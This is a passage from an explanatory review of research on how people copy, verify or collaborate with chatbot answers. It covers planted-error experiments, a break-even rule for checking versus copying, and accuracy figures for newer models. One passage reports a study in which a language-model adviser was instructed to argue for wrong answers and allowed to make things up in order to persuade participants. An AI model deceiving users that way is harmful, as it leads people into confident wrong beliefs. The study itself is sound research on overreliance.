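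That share is high, but the groups had a reason to probe, because their marks depended as much on how they got an answer out of ChatGPT as on their comments on it. The labels also describe groups, so they don't show whether all six members questioned the replies or one did while the others watched. Amos sorted the groups himself and reports no second coder.

No two groups handed in the same answer, and Amos takes this as a sign that the exam preserved academic integrity. But the brute-force group got a different reply each time it sent the same prompt, so groups that copied could also have handed in different answers. Amos doesn't report how many answers were right.

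Yi and colleagues saw more of what people did outside the chat. They taught 318 university students some Python or game theory in a single session and gave 212 of them access to GPT-4o. The software saved the students' drafts every few seconds while they worked on an assignment, so annotators could see whether a student had tried a problem before asking and what happened to the draft afterwards.

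The equation 2x + 10 = 20 can illustrate the five categories. A student who never opens the chat is abstaining. One who types "Solve 2x + 10 = 20" and copies the reply shows rote adoption. A student who asks "I got as far as 2x = 10, what comes next?" is engaged in active trial, and one who asks "Does x = 5 work if I put it back in?" is engaged in verification. A student who corrects the chatbot's answer from x = 15 to x = 5 is doing error correction.

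Each student then got one label for the whole assignment. In the Python course, rote adoption meant asking for final answers to at least 75 percent of the problems without trying them first. Ines pasted in all 20 questions, so she would meet this cut-off if she hadn't already tried them. But Yi and colleagues check for verification first, and her objections to five of the replies would qualify. They would therefore count her among the students with "proactive and critical engagement".

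The rules also differ between the courses. In game theory the cut-off for rote adoption was 50 percent, but the student also had to copy the reply more or less verbatim. Rote adoption was found in 28 of 54 Python students (52 percent) and 47 of 158 game theory students (30 percent). It's impossible to tell how much of this difference is due to the rules.

Counted by problem, about a third of students sought or used a ready-made answer before making a real attempt on the first game theory problem, and more than 80 percent did on the fourth and last. This measure is somewhat looser than rote adoption, but it suggests that many students not labeled as rote adopters still took some answers directly, perhaps because the problems got harder or the 20 minutes were running out.

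Unlike the other categories, error correction requires success, so a student who disputes a wrong reply and ends up with another wrong answer doesn't qualify. It also requires the chatbot to make a mistake. Nobody in the Python course got this label, since GPT-4o solved nearly all the Python problems. Yi and colleagues describe the annotation in detail but give no figure for agreement between annotators.

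### How the setting changes the pattern

Only one of these six studies, the take-home exam, required people to assess the chatbot's replies, but a setting can also make a pattern more common without requiring it. In the second physics study, non-reflection made up 47 percent of prompts to the ordinary chatbot, 23 percent with the chatbot that gave hints and 21 percent with the one that gave three answers. The 47 percent represents only seven of 15 prompts, so the size of the difference is very uncertain.

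An experiment from before ChatGPT supports the same conclusion. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (2020), people answered law school test questions or judged the tone of beer and book reviews with recommendations from an AI system, then described how they had used the recommendations. People used them as a guide beforehand more often than as a check afterwards on the reviews, but not on the law school questions, where the recommendations appeared in a separate pane that encouraged people to find their own answer first. The tasks differed in other ways too, but the separate pane contrasts sharply with Fernandes and colleagues' button for copying the question.

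### Where the schemes match the three patterns, and where they don't

The categories correspond only roughly to copying, verifying and collaborating.

| Scheme | Copying | Verifying | Collaborating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physics, first version | Copy and paste | Some postprocessing | Preprocessing, other postprocessing |
| Physics, second version | Non-reflection | Some reflection | Other reflection, some preprocessing |
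| Take-home exam | Elementary | No category | Probing |
| Quizzes | No category | No category | No category |
| Course trial | Rote adoption | Verification, error correction | Active trial |
| Board games | Solution request | Common ground question, some thinking aloud | Other thinking aloud |

A chat log can make verifying look like copying. The physics students in the first study had pen, paper and a calculator. If Milo had solved a problem on paper, pasted in the question and silently compared the two answers, his log would look like Dana's. One student reported pasting in a question to see how ChatGPT would deal with it, and may not have accepted the reply. The saved drafts in the course trial show an earlier attempt only if the student typed it in. Even the elementary groups in the take-home exam, who sent a single literal prompt, had to assess the reply in writing. Counts based on pasted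 questions therefore probably overstate copying.

Long conversations can mislead in the opposite direction. One Othello player wrote "where?!" and then "now?" four times, following the chatbot's advice. None of the player's five messages contained any reasoning.

The word "we" is no better a guide. Another Othello player asked for the next move and added, "We have 3 more turns to finish my position". Li and colleagues count this as thinking aloud because it shows planning, though they note that the player was reasoning about the exchange with the chatbot, not about the board. Someone who writes "we solved it" after a session may be describing how it felt, whereas a log shows who proposed each step.

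The quiz scheme fits worst, because it records whether a student followed the chatbot, not how the two divided the work. On the lie-detector question, Dana pasted the question and accepted the reply, while Milo solved the problem and then changed his mind. Both would count as "inappropriate reliance", because both followed a wrong reply to a wrong answer. Priya talked the chatbot out of a wrong first reply, so her conversation would count as "self-corrected success" if the coder decided she had not followed the chatbot, and as "serendipitous success" if the coder decided she had.

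## The case that copying leads to wrong answers

Dana got the lie-detector question wrong because the chatbot did, and its reply contained no sign of the mistake. Several groups of researchers think the main danger of copying is that people adopt the chatbot's mistakes without noticing. To test this, they have studied people on tasks where the researchers knew the chatbot would often fail.

Shaw and Nave make the fullest case that copying leads to wrong answers. They say cognitive surrender differs from ordinary offloading because people stop reasoning about the problem themselves. In The Capitol Forum's *Transcript of Conference Call on “Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial”* (2026), Nave gives two signs of surrender. When the chatbot is wrong, people do worse than they would have done without one, and they are still more confident. He adds that when the AI is right, "it makes sense to surrender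 to it".

### Physics students with GPT-3.5

The first physics study by Krupp and colleagues is the earliest of these studies, and its results date from 2023. They chose four olympiad problems that needed only school physics but that GPT-3.5 could not solve outright, and checked that a search engine would not find a page with the solution. Either tool could still help a student who worked through a problem step by step. A comparison group of 12 students worked on the same problems with Google. Two physicists scored each answer from 0 to 3.

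| | ChatGPT | Search engine |
|---|---|---|
| Students | 27 | 12 |
| Average score out of 12 | 1.04 | 1.83 |
| Best score | 6 | 4 |
| Students with no points | 12 | 1 |
| Copy and paste, as published | 42% of cases | 4% of queries |

The two groups had done about equally well on an earlier test without tools. A gap like the one in the main test would arise by chance about 2 percent of the time. Krupp and colleagues attribute the ChatGPT group's low scores to overreliance.

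The scores are weak evidence that copying leads to wrong answers. Both groups scored close to zero, and Krupp and colleagues concede that the problems may have been too hard to show how students normally work. Nine of the 12 search-engine students took part online, while everyone in the ChatGPT group came in person. The search-engine students were also about two semesters further into their degrees. No group worked without a tool, so the ChatGPT students may have done no worse than they would have alone.

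The scores also don't show that copying was to blame, because Krupp and colleagues don't report whether students who pasted in more problems got fewer points. Some of the difference in copying comes from the tools, since there is little reason to paste a whole problem into a search engine. Students may also have copied because they were stuck. One student pasted in a problem because they didn't know how to approach it, and another handed over more of the work as time ran out.

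The students' ratings of the chatbot's replies are better evidence that they missed its mistakes. They could rate each reply good, neutral or bad, and they rated the replies to 165 of their 272 prompts. They rated 47 percent of these replies good, but the physicists judged only about 22 percent of ChatGPT's replies correct.

The paper's abstract overstates this result by saying that students mistook nearly half of the solutions for correct ones. The 47 percent includes replies that were correct. Students recognised 91 percent of the correct replies, and these account for about 20 of the 47 percentage points. Students therefore mistook roughly 27 percent of all replies for correct ones.

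Krupp and colleagues report that students accepted 57 percent of the chatbot's wrong replies, apparently leaving out replies the students marked as neutral. The students had a background in physics and were judging answers to physics problems.

Yet the students did not fully trust ChatGPT. Afterwards, they rated the correctness of its answers at 58 out of 100 on average, while the other group gave the search engine 60. The ChatGPT users seem to have known that it made many mistakes, but not which replies contained them.

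### A chatbot that was wrong half the time

Shaw and Nave avoided the main weakness of the physics study by deciding at random when the chatbot would be wrong. They used problems that tempt people into a particular mistake. For example, if a notebook and a pen cost $2.20 together, and the notebook costs $2 more than the pen, how much is the pen? The answer that comes to mind is 20 cents, but then the notebook alone would cost $2.20. The correct answer is 10 cents. Problems like this make up the Cognitive Reflection Test, which psychologists use to see whether people check their first thought.

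Each participant got seven such problems. In most conditions, GPT-4o was available beside each problem, and people could use or ignore it. Hidden instructions made it give either the correct answer or the tempting wrong one, with a short explanation. Shaw and Nave ran three experiments with 1,372 people in total and preregistered them, recording their hypotheses beforehand.

In the first experiment, 121 people worked alone and 238 had the chatbot. Those with the chatbot opened it on slightly more than half of the problems. The published scores include the problems on which people never opened the chat, so they understate the effect of reading a reply. The last column of this table gives an estimate for the problems on which people did open it, assuming that the chatbot made no difference on the others.

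| | Right answers, all problems | Right answers, chat opened (estimate) |
|---|---|---|
| No chatbot | 45.8% | about 46% |
| Chatbot gave the correct answer | 71.0% | about 93% |
| Chatbot gave the wrong answer | 31.5% | about 19% |

Across all problems, a correct chatbot raised accuracy by 25 percentage points and a wrong one lowered it by 14, which Shaw and Nave round to 15 in their abstract. Among people who opened the chat, the gain was about 47 points and the loss about 27.

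Who had a chatbot and when it was wrong were both random, so the wrong replies must have caused the loss. That makes this much stronger evidence than the physics scores. It also confirms Nave's first sign, since people whose chatbot was wrong did worse than people without one.

#### Why both 73 and 80 percent appear

Reports of this research give two figures for how often people followed a wrong answer. Both come from the paper and cover only the problems on which people had opened the chat.

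When the chatbot gave a wrong answer, people followed it 79.8 percent of the time in the first experiment. Across all three experiments, including the conditions in which people had a time limit or earned money for correct answers, they followed it 73.2 percent of the time. They rejected it and answered correctly 19.7 percent of the time, and rejected it but gave another wrong answer the remaining 7.1 percent.

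Neither figure is the share of people who surrendered. Shaw and Nave infer how people were thinking from their answers, counting every wrong answer that matches the chatbot's as surrender and every correct override as offloading. By this rule, Milo counts as having surrendered, just as Dana does, even though he had worked out an answer himself.

The choice of problems also inflates both figures. People working alone got 54 percent of the problems wrong, and Shaw says on the Capitol Forum call that wrong answers on this test are generally the tempting ones. The chatbot gave those same wrong answers. So if 80 percent of people ended up with the chatbot's wrong answer, roughly two thirds of them would probably have been wrong anyway, mostly in the same way. The chatbot may have confirmed their first thought, or they may never have thought of an answer themselves. The loss of about 27 points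 is a better measure of the harm than the 80 percent.

#### Confidence

At the end of the first experiment, people rated their overall confidence from 0 to 100. Those with the chatbot averaged 77, compared with 65 for those without it.

Part of that increase in confidence was justified. The chatbot was right about half the time, and people who had it got about 51 percent of the problems right overall, compared with 46 percent for people working alone. But their confidence rose by 12 points, while their accuracy rose by about five. Confidence also didn't clearly fall among people who happened to get more wrong replies.

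In the third experiment, people reported their confidence after each answer, and they were about as sure when the chatbot was wrong as when it was right. This result comes closer to Nave's second sign.

### Time limits, pay and feedback

If people copy because checking takes effort, a time limit should make them copy more and a reward for accuracy should make them copy less. Shaw and Nave tested the time limit in their second experiment, with 485 people. Everyone could use the chatbot on all but one problem, which served as the baseline, and about half had only 30 seconds per problem.

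The time limit cut accuracy on the baseline problem from 47 to 33 percent. It didn't clearly make people more willing to accept a wrong reply, since they accepted one 72 percent of the time with the limit and 75 percent without it. People under the limit who had opened the chat at least twice got 71 percent of the problems right when the chatbot was right and 12 percent when it was wrong, so their results depended almost entirely on whether the chatbot was right. When it was, using it more than made up for the lack of time.

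In the third experiment, 450 people worked without a time limit. Some earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer, and learned straight away whether each answer was right.

| | No pay or feedback | Pay and feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers, no chatbot (one problem) | 42.4% | 64.2% |
| Right answers, chatbot correct | 68.5% | 81.0% |
| Right answers, chatbot wrong | 30.7% | 45.5% |
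| Wrong replies overridden, chat opened | 20.0% | 42.3% |

With pay and feedback, people overrode the chatbot's wrong replies twice as often. They also accepted correct replies slightly more often, so they were not simply becoming suspicious of it. Shaw and Nave conclude that people can check a chatbot's answers when they have a reason to. However, people still accepted most of the wrong replies.

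Pay and feedback helped people when the chatbot was wrong, but helped them more on the problem they solved alone. With a wrong chatbot, the unpaid group scored about 12 points lower than when working alone, and the paid group about 19 points lower. The difference between those drops could be chance, but there is no sign that pay and feedback reduced the harm.

That experiment can't separate the effect of pay from the effect of feedback. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, varied feedback without changing pay. Participants first answered 30 two-option questions about physics, probability, logic and facts. They then discussed five of the questions with an adviser, usually a language model told to argue for a particular answer and allowed to make things up. The adviser argued for the correct answer every time with some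 participants, and for the wrong answer every time with others.

With feedback after each conversation, people adopted a consistently right model's answers 67 percent of the time and a consistently wrong model's answers 21 percent. Without feedback, they did not learn which model was reliable, and adopted the wrong model's answers 48 percent of the time and the right model's 38 percent.

People who copy from a chatbot at home usually get little feedback on whether the answer is right. A program gives some feedback when it crashes, but someone who asks about a contract or a diet may not find out for months, if ever, that the answer was wrong.

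Shaw recommends in PsyPost that people who want to protect their critical thinking should verify by forming their own answer first and then using AI to challenge it. Everyone in Jones and colleagues' experiments recorded an answer before talking to the adviser, but in the first experiment, 51 percent of people were right about the last question before the conversation and 47 percent afterwards.

That isn't a fair test of verifying with an ordinary chatbot, because the model was trying to persuade people and was wrong about half the time on that question. Still, having their own answer didn't protect people much when the chatbot gave good arguments for a different one.

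### Film questions and "I don't know"

A person who doesn't know the answer can also leave the question unanswered. Unlike Shaw and Nave's paper, *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026) measured this, in five experiments with 3,132 people.

Marcoccia and colleagues asked six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham* and the vehicle Monica drives in the Italian comedy *Like a Cat on a Highway*. They picked details that people rarely write about online, so that a language model would tend to invent an answer. The model they used, Step 3.5 Flash, answered wrongly almost every time. Participants typed their answers and could always decline to give one.

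Their three most striking results come from different parts of the research:

- **Saying "I don't know".** In the second experiment, people without AI declined to answer 44 percent of the questions, and people who could ask for AI advice declined 3 percent. This is the largest drop of the five. In the experiment that also measured confidence, the drop was from 17 to 1 percent.
- **Accuracy.** The share of correct answers was 27.5 percent without AI and 9.2 percent with it, pooled over the groups that had no money at stake.
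- **Confidence.** Average confidence rose from 30 to 76 out of 100, in the only experiment that measured it and again without money at stake.

In the later experiments, some participants gained 10 cents for each correct answer and lost 10 cents for each wrong one, while "I don't know" cost nothing. In the fourth experiment, they were reminded of this at every question. These are the results of that experiment, with the wrong answers worked out by subtraction.

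| | Right | "I don't know" | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI, no money at stake | 28% | 32% | 40% |
| AI available, no money at stake | 11% | 2% | 87% |
| No AI, money at stake | 27% | 41% | 32% |
| AI available, money at stake | 16% | 8% | 76% |

Under that payment rule, a person should answer only if they are more likely to be right than wrong. These percentages imply an average loss over six questions of about 3 cents without AI and 36 cents with it. Having money at stake made people ask for advice less often, on 4.5 questions instead of 5.3, but they still accepted many wrong answers.

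With AI advice, people must have given up answers that would have counted as correct. If they had used the advice only where they would otherwise have said "I don't know", the share of correct answers would have stayed at 28 percent, but it fell to 11 percent when no money was at stake.

The marking may explain some of that fall. "A car" counted as a correct answer to the question about Monica's vehicle, and green, brown and blue were all accepted as colours for a cartoon turtle. A vague guess therefore had a good chance of being marked correct, while a person who copied a precise but wrong answer probably got no marks.

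In the fifth experiment, the AI answer appeared beside every question without anyone asking for it, and no money was at stake. The share of "I don't know" answers still fell from 35 to 1 percent, and the share of correct answers fell from 27 to 7 percent. People can therefore adopt a chatbot's mistakes without choosing to consult it, which matters now that search engines put AI summaries above their results.

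Marcoccia and colleagues argue that this can't be sensible delegation, because the AI was nearly always wrong. But the participants didn't know that. Someone who has found chatbots reliable on film trivia has good reason to trust one about a film they barely remember, and can't tell that researchers picked the questions to make it fail. The experiments show that people didn't detect the errors, but they don't show that it was unreasonable to trust the answers.

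### Errors chosen in advance

All of these researchers arranged for the chatbot to fail. Krupp and colleagues chose problems it couldn't solve directly, Shaw and Nave made it wrong about half the time, and Marcoccia and colleagues looked for questions that would make it invent things. Their results show what happens to people who accept a wrong answer, but not how often an ordinary user gets one or whether copying lowers accuracy overall.

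The researchers largely agree. Marcoccia and colleagues write that they weren't trying to estimate how accurate AI assistants are, and they say they didn't test an AI that is usually correct. Shaw calls his experiments "a clean demonstration of the phenomenon rather than a complete map" of how people use AI.

The choice of model matters a lot even for the film questions. Marcoccia and colleagues also gave them to three stronger models in July 2026 and printed the replies. All three got the question about Monica's car wrong, but by the paper's list of acceptable answers, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash each got the other five right. Someone who copied from either of them would have scored about 83 percent, three times the score of people working alone.

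Shaw and Nave's own data support the same conclusion. People who had their chatbot got slightly more answers right overall than people who didn't, even though it was wrong far more often than a current model would be on such problems. The error rate at which copying stops helping depends on how well the person would do alone.

This objection doesn't apply to the law school test, because Fernandes and colleagues neither tampered with the chatbot nor chose questions to make it fail. The copiers overestimated their scores, which fits the claim that people don't notice the mistakes they copy, but they scored about as well as the people who verified.

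The experiments also tested only particular kinds of error. Shaw and Nave's wrong answers were tempting, but people could check them with a little arithmetic. People who hadn't seen the film couldn't work out the colour of a uniform by thinking about it. A strong chatbot's mistakes on a hard problem are probably neither tempting in the way Shaw and Nave's wrong answers were nor easy to check, so people may accept them at different rates.

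Defenders of the view reply that the remaining errors of a more reliable chatbot may be harder to catch. Shaw suggests on the Capitol Forum call that people who get good results from AI on structured tasks such as coding come to trust it and then rely on it in areas where it is much less accurate.

Jones and colleagues' first experiment offers some support. The model argued against each person's answer to the last question, whether or not that answer was right. When it argued for a false answer, it persuaded 23 of the 24 people for whom it had been right four times in a row, and 15 of the 21 for whom it had been right only half the time. These are small groups, and the last question was always one the person had felt unsure about. But if the pattern holds for ordinary chatbots, people who copy from a more accurate one will meet fewer mistakes and accept a larger share of them.

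## The case that copying is accurate when the chatbot is better than the user

A person who accepts every answer gets the chatbot's score. Dana got the lie-detector question wrong by copying, but in the earlier example of 20 questions she scored 15, while Milo overrode six of the same chatbot's answers and scored 14. On this view, someone less accurate than the chatbot gains by copying, even if they never notice a mistake, and can lose accuracy by overriding its answers.

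The law school test by Fernandes and colleagues fits this fairly well. The average participant scored slightly below ChatGPT alone, though more than half beat ChatGPT's average. Participants who said they copied also averaged slightly less than ChatGPT, so even they may have occasionally interfered with its answers.

### The break-even rule

Whether checking pays depends on three probabilities:

- **c** is the chatbot's accuracy.
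- **r** is the chance that the user ends up right when the chatbot is right.
- **w** is the chance that the user ends up right when the chatbot is wrong.

The user's accuracy is the sum of the two ways of ending up right:

accuracy = c·r + (1 − c)·w

For someone who copies everything, r is 1 and w is 0, so accuracy is simply c. Checking therefore beats copying when

c·r + (1 − c)·w > c

Moving c·r to the right-hand side gives (1 − c)·w > c·(1 − r), and dividing gives the rule:

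w / (1 − r) > c / (1 − c)

The w on the left is the share of the chatbot's wrong answers that the user corrects, and 1 − r is the share of its right answers that the user spoils. The right side is the number of right answers the chatbot gives for each wrong one. A user who spoils no right answers can only gain by checking. For everyone else, the right side is a threshold that rises with the chatbot's accuracy. If the chatbot is right more than half the time, these users have to correct its wrong answers at a higher rate than they spoil its right ones to gain from checking.

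Milo's chatbot was right on 15 questions out of 20, so his threshold was 3. He corrected two of its five wrong answers (w = 0.4) and spoiled three of its 15 right ones (1 − r = 0.2). His ratio was 2, which is below the threshold, and he scored 14, one point less than the chatbot. If he had corrected four of the five, his ratio would have been 4 and he would have scored 16.

The last column of this table assumes that the user corrects half of the chatbot's mistakes. It shows what share of the chatbot's right answers the user could change to wrong ones before copying became more accurate.

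| Chatbot's accuracy (c) | Threshold | Right answers the user can afford to spoil |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.33 | All of them |
| 0.6825 (ChatGPT on the law school test) | 2.15 | 23% |
| 0.95 | 19 | 2.6% |

The first row resembles the situation of the physics students with GPT-3.5, who risked little accuracy by distrusting it. In the last row, a user who corrected every mistake but also changed 6 percent of the right answers to wrong ones would do worse than a user who copied everything.

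A user who can't tell right replies from wrong ones will override both equally often. Overriding a right reply introduces an error, but overriding a wrong one doesn't always fix it, so checking improves accuracy only if the chatbot is wrong more than half the time.

The rule also explains how the experiments with planted errors can be sound while copying is still a good policy elsewhere. By a rough estimate from Shaw and Nave's first experiment, people who opened the chat were right about 93 percent of the time when the chatbot was right and 19 percent of the time when it was wrong. Their rate of being right when it was wrong was therefore about 2.7 times their rate of being wrong when it was right. The threshold for this ratio was only 1 because the chatbot was right half the time, and they scored about six points more than they would have by always copying. With the same two rates and a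 chatbot that was right 95 percent of the time, they would score about six points less than a copier.

This arithmetic leaves out the effort of checking. *When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) includes it, for a user who either accepts an AI system's answer or solves the problem alone. A rational user accepts the answer if

P(AI) ≥ P(user) − λ / (γ + β)

Here P is the user's or the chatbot's chance of being right, λ is the cost of the effort, γ is the gain from a right answer and β is the loss from a wrong one. Suppose solving a question takes effort worth 2 cents, a right answer earns 10 cents and a wrong one loses 10. The last term is then 0.1, so a person who would be right 75 percent of the time should still accept answers from a chatbot that is right 70 percent of the time. Some overreliance may therefore come from the pay-offs rather than misplaced trust.

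### What happens when people check an AI system's answers

*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) gives enough detail to apply the rule to real decisions. It pools ten datasets with over 41,000 judgments, in which people chose between two options in tasks such as diagnosing skin lesions, spotting deepfakes and classifying reviews. The AI systems, mostly not chatbots, were right 77 percent of the time, which puts the threshold at 3.3.

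| | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all cases | 77% | 23% |
| Cases where the person's first answer differed, as a share of all cases | 21% | 13% |
| How often people ended up right in those cases | 34% | 80% |

If people who initially agreed with the AI kept their answer, r is about 0.82 and w about 0.45. The ratio w/(1 − r) is then 2.5, below the 3.3 needed to do better than accepting all the advice. People with advice were right roughly 74 percent of the time, about three points less than if they had accepted everything. When the advice contradicted them, they rejected 80 percent of the wrong advice but also 66 percent of the right advice, which was more common.

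Berger and colleagues recommend instead that the person and the AI answer separately, and that a second person settle any disagreement without seeing the AI's answer. This method beat ordinary advice in all ten datasets. By the same arithmetic, however, it gets about 77 percent right, so two people working with an AI system do about as well on average as one person copying from it.

People's scores can rise because they accept more advice, without getting better at judging it. Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (*When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, 2026) asked 240 people to assess used-car prices with an AI system that was right 75 percent of the time. Written explanations improved people's accuracy, but they also made people follow the advice more often, whether it was right or wrong. Because the advice was usually right, following it more often would by itself raise their scores.

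Some people lose little accuracy when they judge a chatbot's answers themselves instead of copying them. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), teams answering questions with AI help missed only 3.9 percent of their chances to adopt a correct answer from the AI. Wrong advice misled them on 1.7 percent of the questions they had first got right. But when one AI confirmed a team's wrong answer, the team failed to adopt correct help from an AI 64.5 percent of the time.

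#### The meta-analysis and its update

The broadest evidence comes from a 2024 meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, covering 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. They express each result as Hedges' g, roughly the gap between two averages divided by the standard deviation, to pool experiments with different scoring. People with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than whichever was better alone, the people or the AI (g = −0.23).

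The second figure combines two opposite results. In experiments where the AI was better than the person, the pair did clearly worse than the AI alone (g = −0.54), whereas a person who copied every answer would have matched it. When the person was better than the AI, the pair did better than either alone (g = 0.46).

Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate the difference with two tasks from the same research, which used the same interface and equally accurate AI systems.

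| Task | Person alone | AI alone | Person with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Classifying bird images | 81% | 73% | 90% |

The threshold was 2.7 in both. People classifying birds must have corrected at least 63 percent of the AI's mistakes to raise the score from 73 to 90 percent. People judging hotel reviews, who did little better than chance alone, spoiled more right answers than they corrected wrong ones. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at deciding when to trust the AI. If so, the people who have the most to gain from a chatbot are also the least able to improve on its answers.

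Most of those experiments used older kinds of AI. The October 2026 update is more relevant to chatbots because it includes only generative AI. AI agents did the searching, screening and data extraction for it. Vaccaro and colleagues again found that people with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than either people or AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.35). The second figure comes from only 54 experiments. Leaving out the eight with the most unusual results shrinks it to −0.20, which is still unlikely to be due to chance.

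Both analyses use the higher of two uncertain averages as the baseline, which makes it slightly too high. They also don't separate copiers from people who checked, so they show that the typical mixture of accepting and overriding reduced accuracy, but not that every way of checking does. In the newer data, pairs did better when the person and the AI handled different parts of the task. Vaccaro and colleagues treat that result as a hypothesis, because experiments that divide the task may also differ in other ways.

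### The course trial with GPT-4o

For most students, the alternative to copying is working without a chatbot, and the course trial by Yi and colleagues compares the two directly. They randomly gave two thirds of the students in each course access to GPT-4o and barred the others from using any language model. Everyone studied for 40 minutes, worked on an assignment for 20, reviewed practice questions for 20 and then took a 20-minute exam with new problems. The first group could use GPT-4o until the exam. The top 30 percent, based on score and speed in the assignment and the exam, earned a bonus.

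This table compares each pattern with the students who had no chatbot.

| Pattern | Python students | Game theory students | Assignment score | Exam score, without the chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abstention | 5 | 33 | No clear difference | Similar |
| Rote adoption | 28 | 47 | Generally higher | Little benefit |
| Active trial | 16 | 47 | Generally higher | Generally higher |
| Verification | 5 | 7 | Generally higher | Generally higher |
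| Error correction | 0 | 24 | Generally higher | Generally higher |

The assignment scores support the case for copying. Students who copied did better than students who worked alone, and the gains were especially clear in Python, where GPT-4o was right nearly every time. In game theory, the students who knew least gained most from having the chatbot, and the gain shrank by about 1.4 points with each step from low to medium to high prior knowledge. The Python results showed the same pattern, but that could be chance.

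The trial doesn't show whether copying or checking worked better on the assignment, because Yi and colleagues compared each pattern only with the control group. Students also chose their own pattern, and in game theory each step up in prior knowledge made a student about 16 percentage points more likely to try, verify or correct. The error-correction group has a further advantage because it includes only students who made a successful correction.

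The game theory logs show why checking is hard to do well. GPT-4o was highly accurate on the easy problem parts, much less accurate on the medium ones and in between on the hard ones. Students corrected its mistakes most often on the easy parts, usually after the chatbot had given the right answer in a later reply. On the medium and hard parts, where the chatbot was less reliable, they corrected fewer of its mistakes and rejected more of its right answers, so they made fewer corrections for each right answer they rejected.

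On the exam, however, students who had copied lost most or all of their advantage, while those who had tried the problems first or questioned the replies generally scored above the control group. The exam came straight after the review, so it didn't measure how much students remembered weeks later.

### How accurate newer models are

GPT-4o got about two thirds of the law school questions right, so users had some room to improve on its answers. Bonmu Ku tested eight models released in 2025 for *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score*. On 633 logical reasoning questions from past tests, GPT-5 got 99.1 percent right with extended reasoning and 95.3 percent without it. These questions may have been in its training data, but GPT-5 also got 49 of 50 right on a test published after that data ended.

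Even the best models are less accurate on other legal tasks. Vals AI's *LegalBench* (2026) ranks language models on a broad set of legal reasoning tasks, and Claude Fable 5 had the highest score in October 2026, at 88.56 percent. The difference between these scores and those on the law school admission test shows that the threshold depends on the task as well as the model. It doesn't show whether models have improved or declined, because the tests are different.

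| Model and task | Accuracy | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 Distill 7B (a small model), LSAT logical reasoning | 54.0% | 1.2 |
| GPT-4o, the 20 questions in the ChatGPT experiment | 68.25% | 2.15 |
| Claude Fable 5, LegalBench | 88.56% | 7.7 |
| GPT-5 without extended reasoning, LSAT logical reasoning | 95.3% | 20 |
| GPT-5 with extended reasoning, LSAT logical reasoning | 99.1% | 110 |

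GPT-5 scores 99.1 percent, which means nine mistakes in 1,000 questions. A user who corrected all nine would still do worse than someone who copied every answer if they also changed ten of the other 991 answers to wrong ones. Very few people could check answers accurately enough to avoid this. Ku puts the median score of students admitted to Harvard Law School at 174 out of 180, and GPT-5's result on the newer test converts to 180.

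However, thresholds near the top of the scale are imprecise. When Ku ran GPT-5 on the same set of past tests again, including the reading comprehension questions, its accuracy was 97.3 percent instead of 98.8. That 1.5-point difference lowers the threshold from about 82 to 36.

Copiers don't need to write careful prompts to get these scores. Ku tried a plain request for the answer, detailed instructions to reason like an expert, and an instruction to reply with only a letter. GPT-5 scored between 98.6 and 98.8 percent with all three.

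Ku also asked each question five times and took the most common answer. For GPT-5, this corrected 18 of about 28 first-answer mistakes on the past tests and made no correct answers wrong. This result conflicts with his conclusion that the best models mostly repeat their errors and that asking again hardly helps. The overall score rose only slightly because there were so few mistakes left to correct. Asking a strong chatbot the same question in several new chats may therefore be a better check than one's own judgment, at least for someone who finds the problem hard.

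The course trial suggests that newer models have raised the threshold outside law as well. Yi and colleagues tested ten models on the assignment questions, from GPT-4o to Claude Sonnet 4.6, released in February 2026. All ten did well in Python, and their failures often came from breaking a rule of the exercise, such as a ban on certain imports, rather than from faulty logic. On the medium and hard game theory questions, the newer models were clearly more accurate.

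### Objections

Copying is a good policy only if c is high, and people rarely know what c is. In the ChatGPT experiment, participants guessed on average that the chatbot alone would get 17.74 of the 20 questions right, which implies a threshold of about 8, but the real threshold was 2.15. People can also underestimate c, for instance if they still judge chatbots by the mistakes of an older model.

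Even a correct value of c is an average, and the chatbot may be more accurate on some kinds of question than others. Suppose it gets 89 of 90 routine questions right but only six of ten unusual ones, for a total of 95 out of 100. A person who would get eight of the unusual questions right could copy the routine answers, solve the unusual questions alone and score 97. The break-even rule still holds, but the person applies it separately to each kind of question, with a threshold of 89 for routine questions and 1.5 for unusual ones.

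It is hard to know which questions are the unusual ones. One option is to use the AI's own uncertainty to find them. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) tests this on 122 questions where the model had low confidence. Showing people the model's two most likely answers raised their accuracy by 17.4 points on the questions it had got right. On those it had got wrong, the gain was 5.3 points, which could be chance. So even among questions selected for low confidence, people improved less on the ones where the model needed correcting.

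The rule also counts every mistake equally. A person who asks about the dose of a medicine may sensibly accept a lower overall score to catch one dangerous error. They could still be better off if checking led them to replace several correct answers with harmless mistakes, for example by misreading a source.

The person, or whoever is relying on them, may also want something other than a high score. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* points out that people who follow an accurate system on everything can perform well while merely complying with it. Someone hired to review an AI system's output adds nothing to its accuracy by copying it, even if the joint score is high. Students usually want to be able to solve the problems later, and the rote adopters in the course trial did well on the assignment, but their exam results showed little benefit.

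## The case that active use pays off

In the course trial, students who copied did well on the assignment but lost most or all of that advantage on the exam. Other researchers have found similar results, and several recommend using a chatbot actively, by reasoning with it, asking it for explanations or checking its work, instead of just taking its answers.

Active use could help people get more answers right while they have the chatbot, or do better later without it. The evidence for the later benefit is considerably stronger. When a chatbot's answers are reliable, people who simply ask for them tend to do best during the task, but they often do worst once the chatbot is gone. In most of these experiments, researchers randomly assigned who got a chatbot, but those who got one chose how to use it.

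### Consultants working with GPT-4

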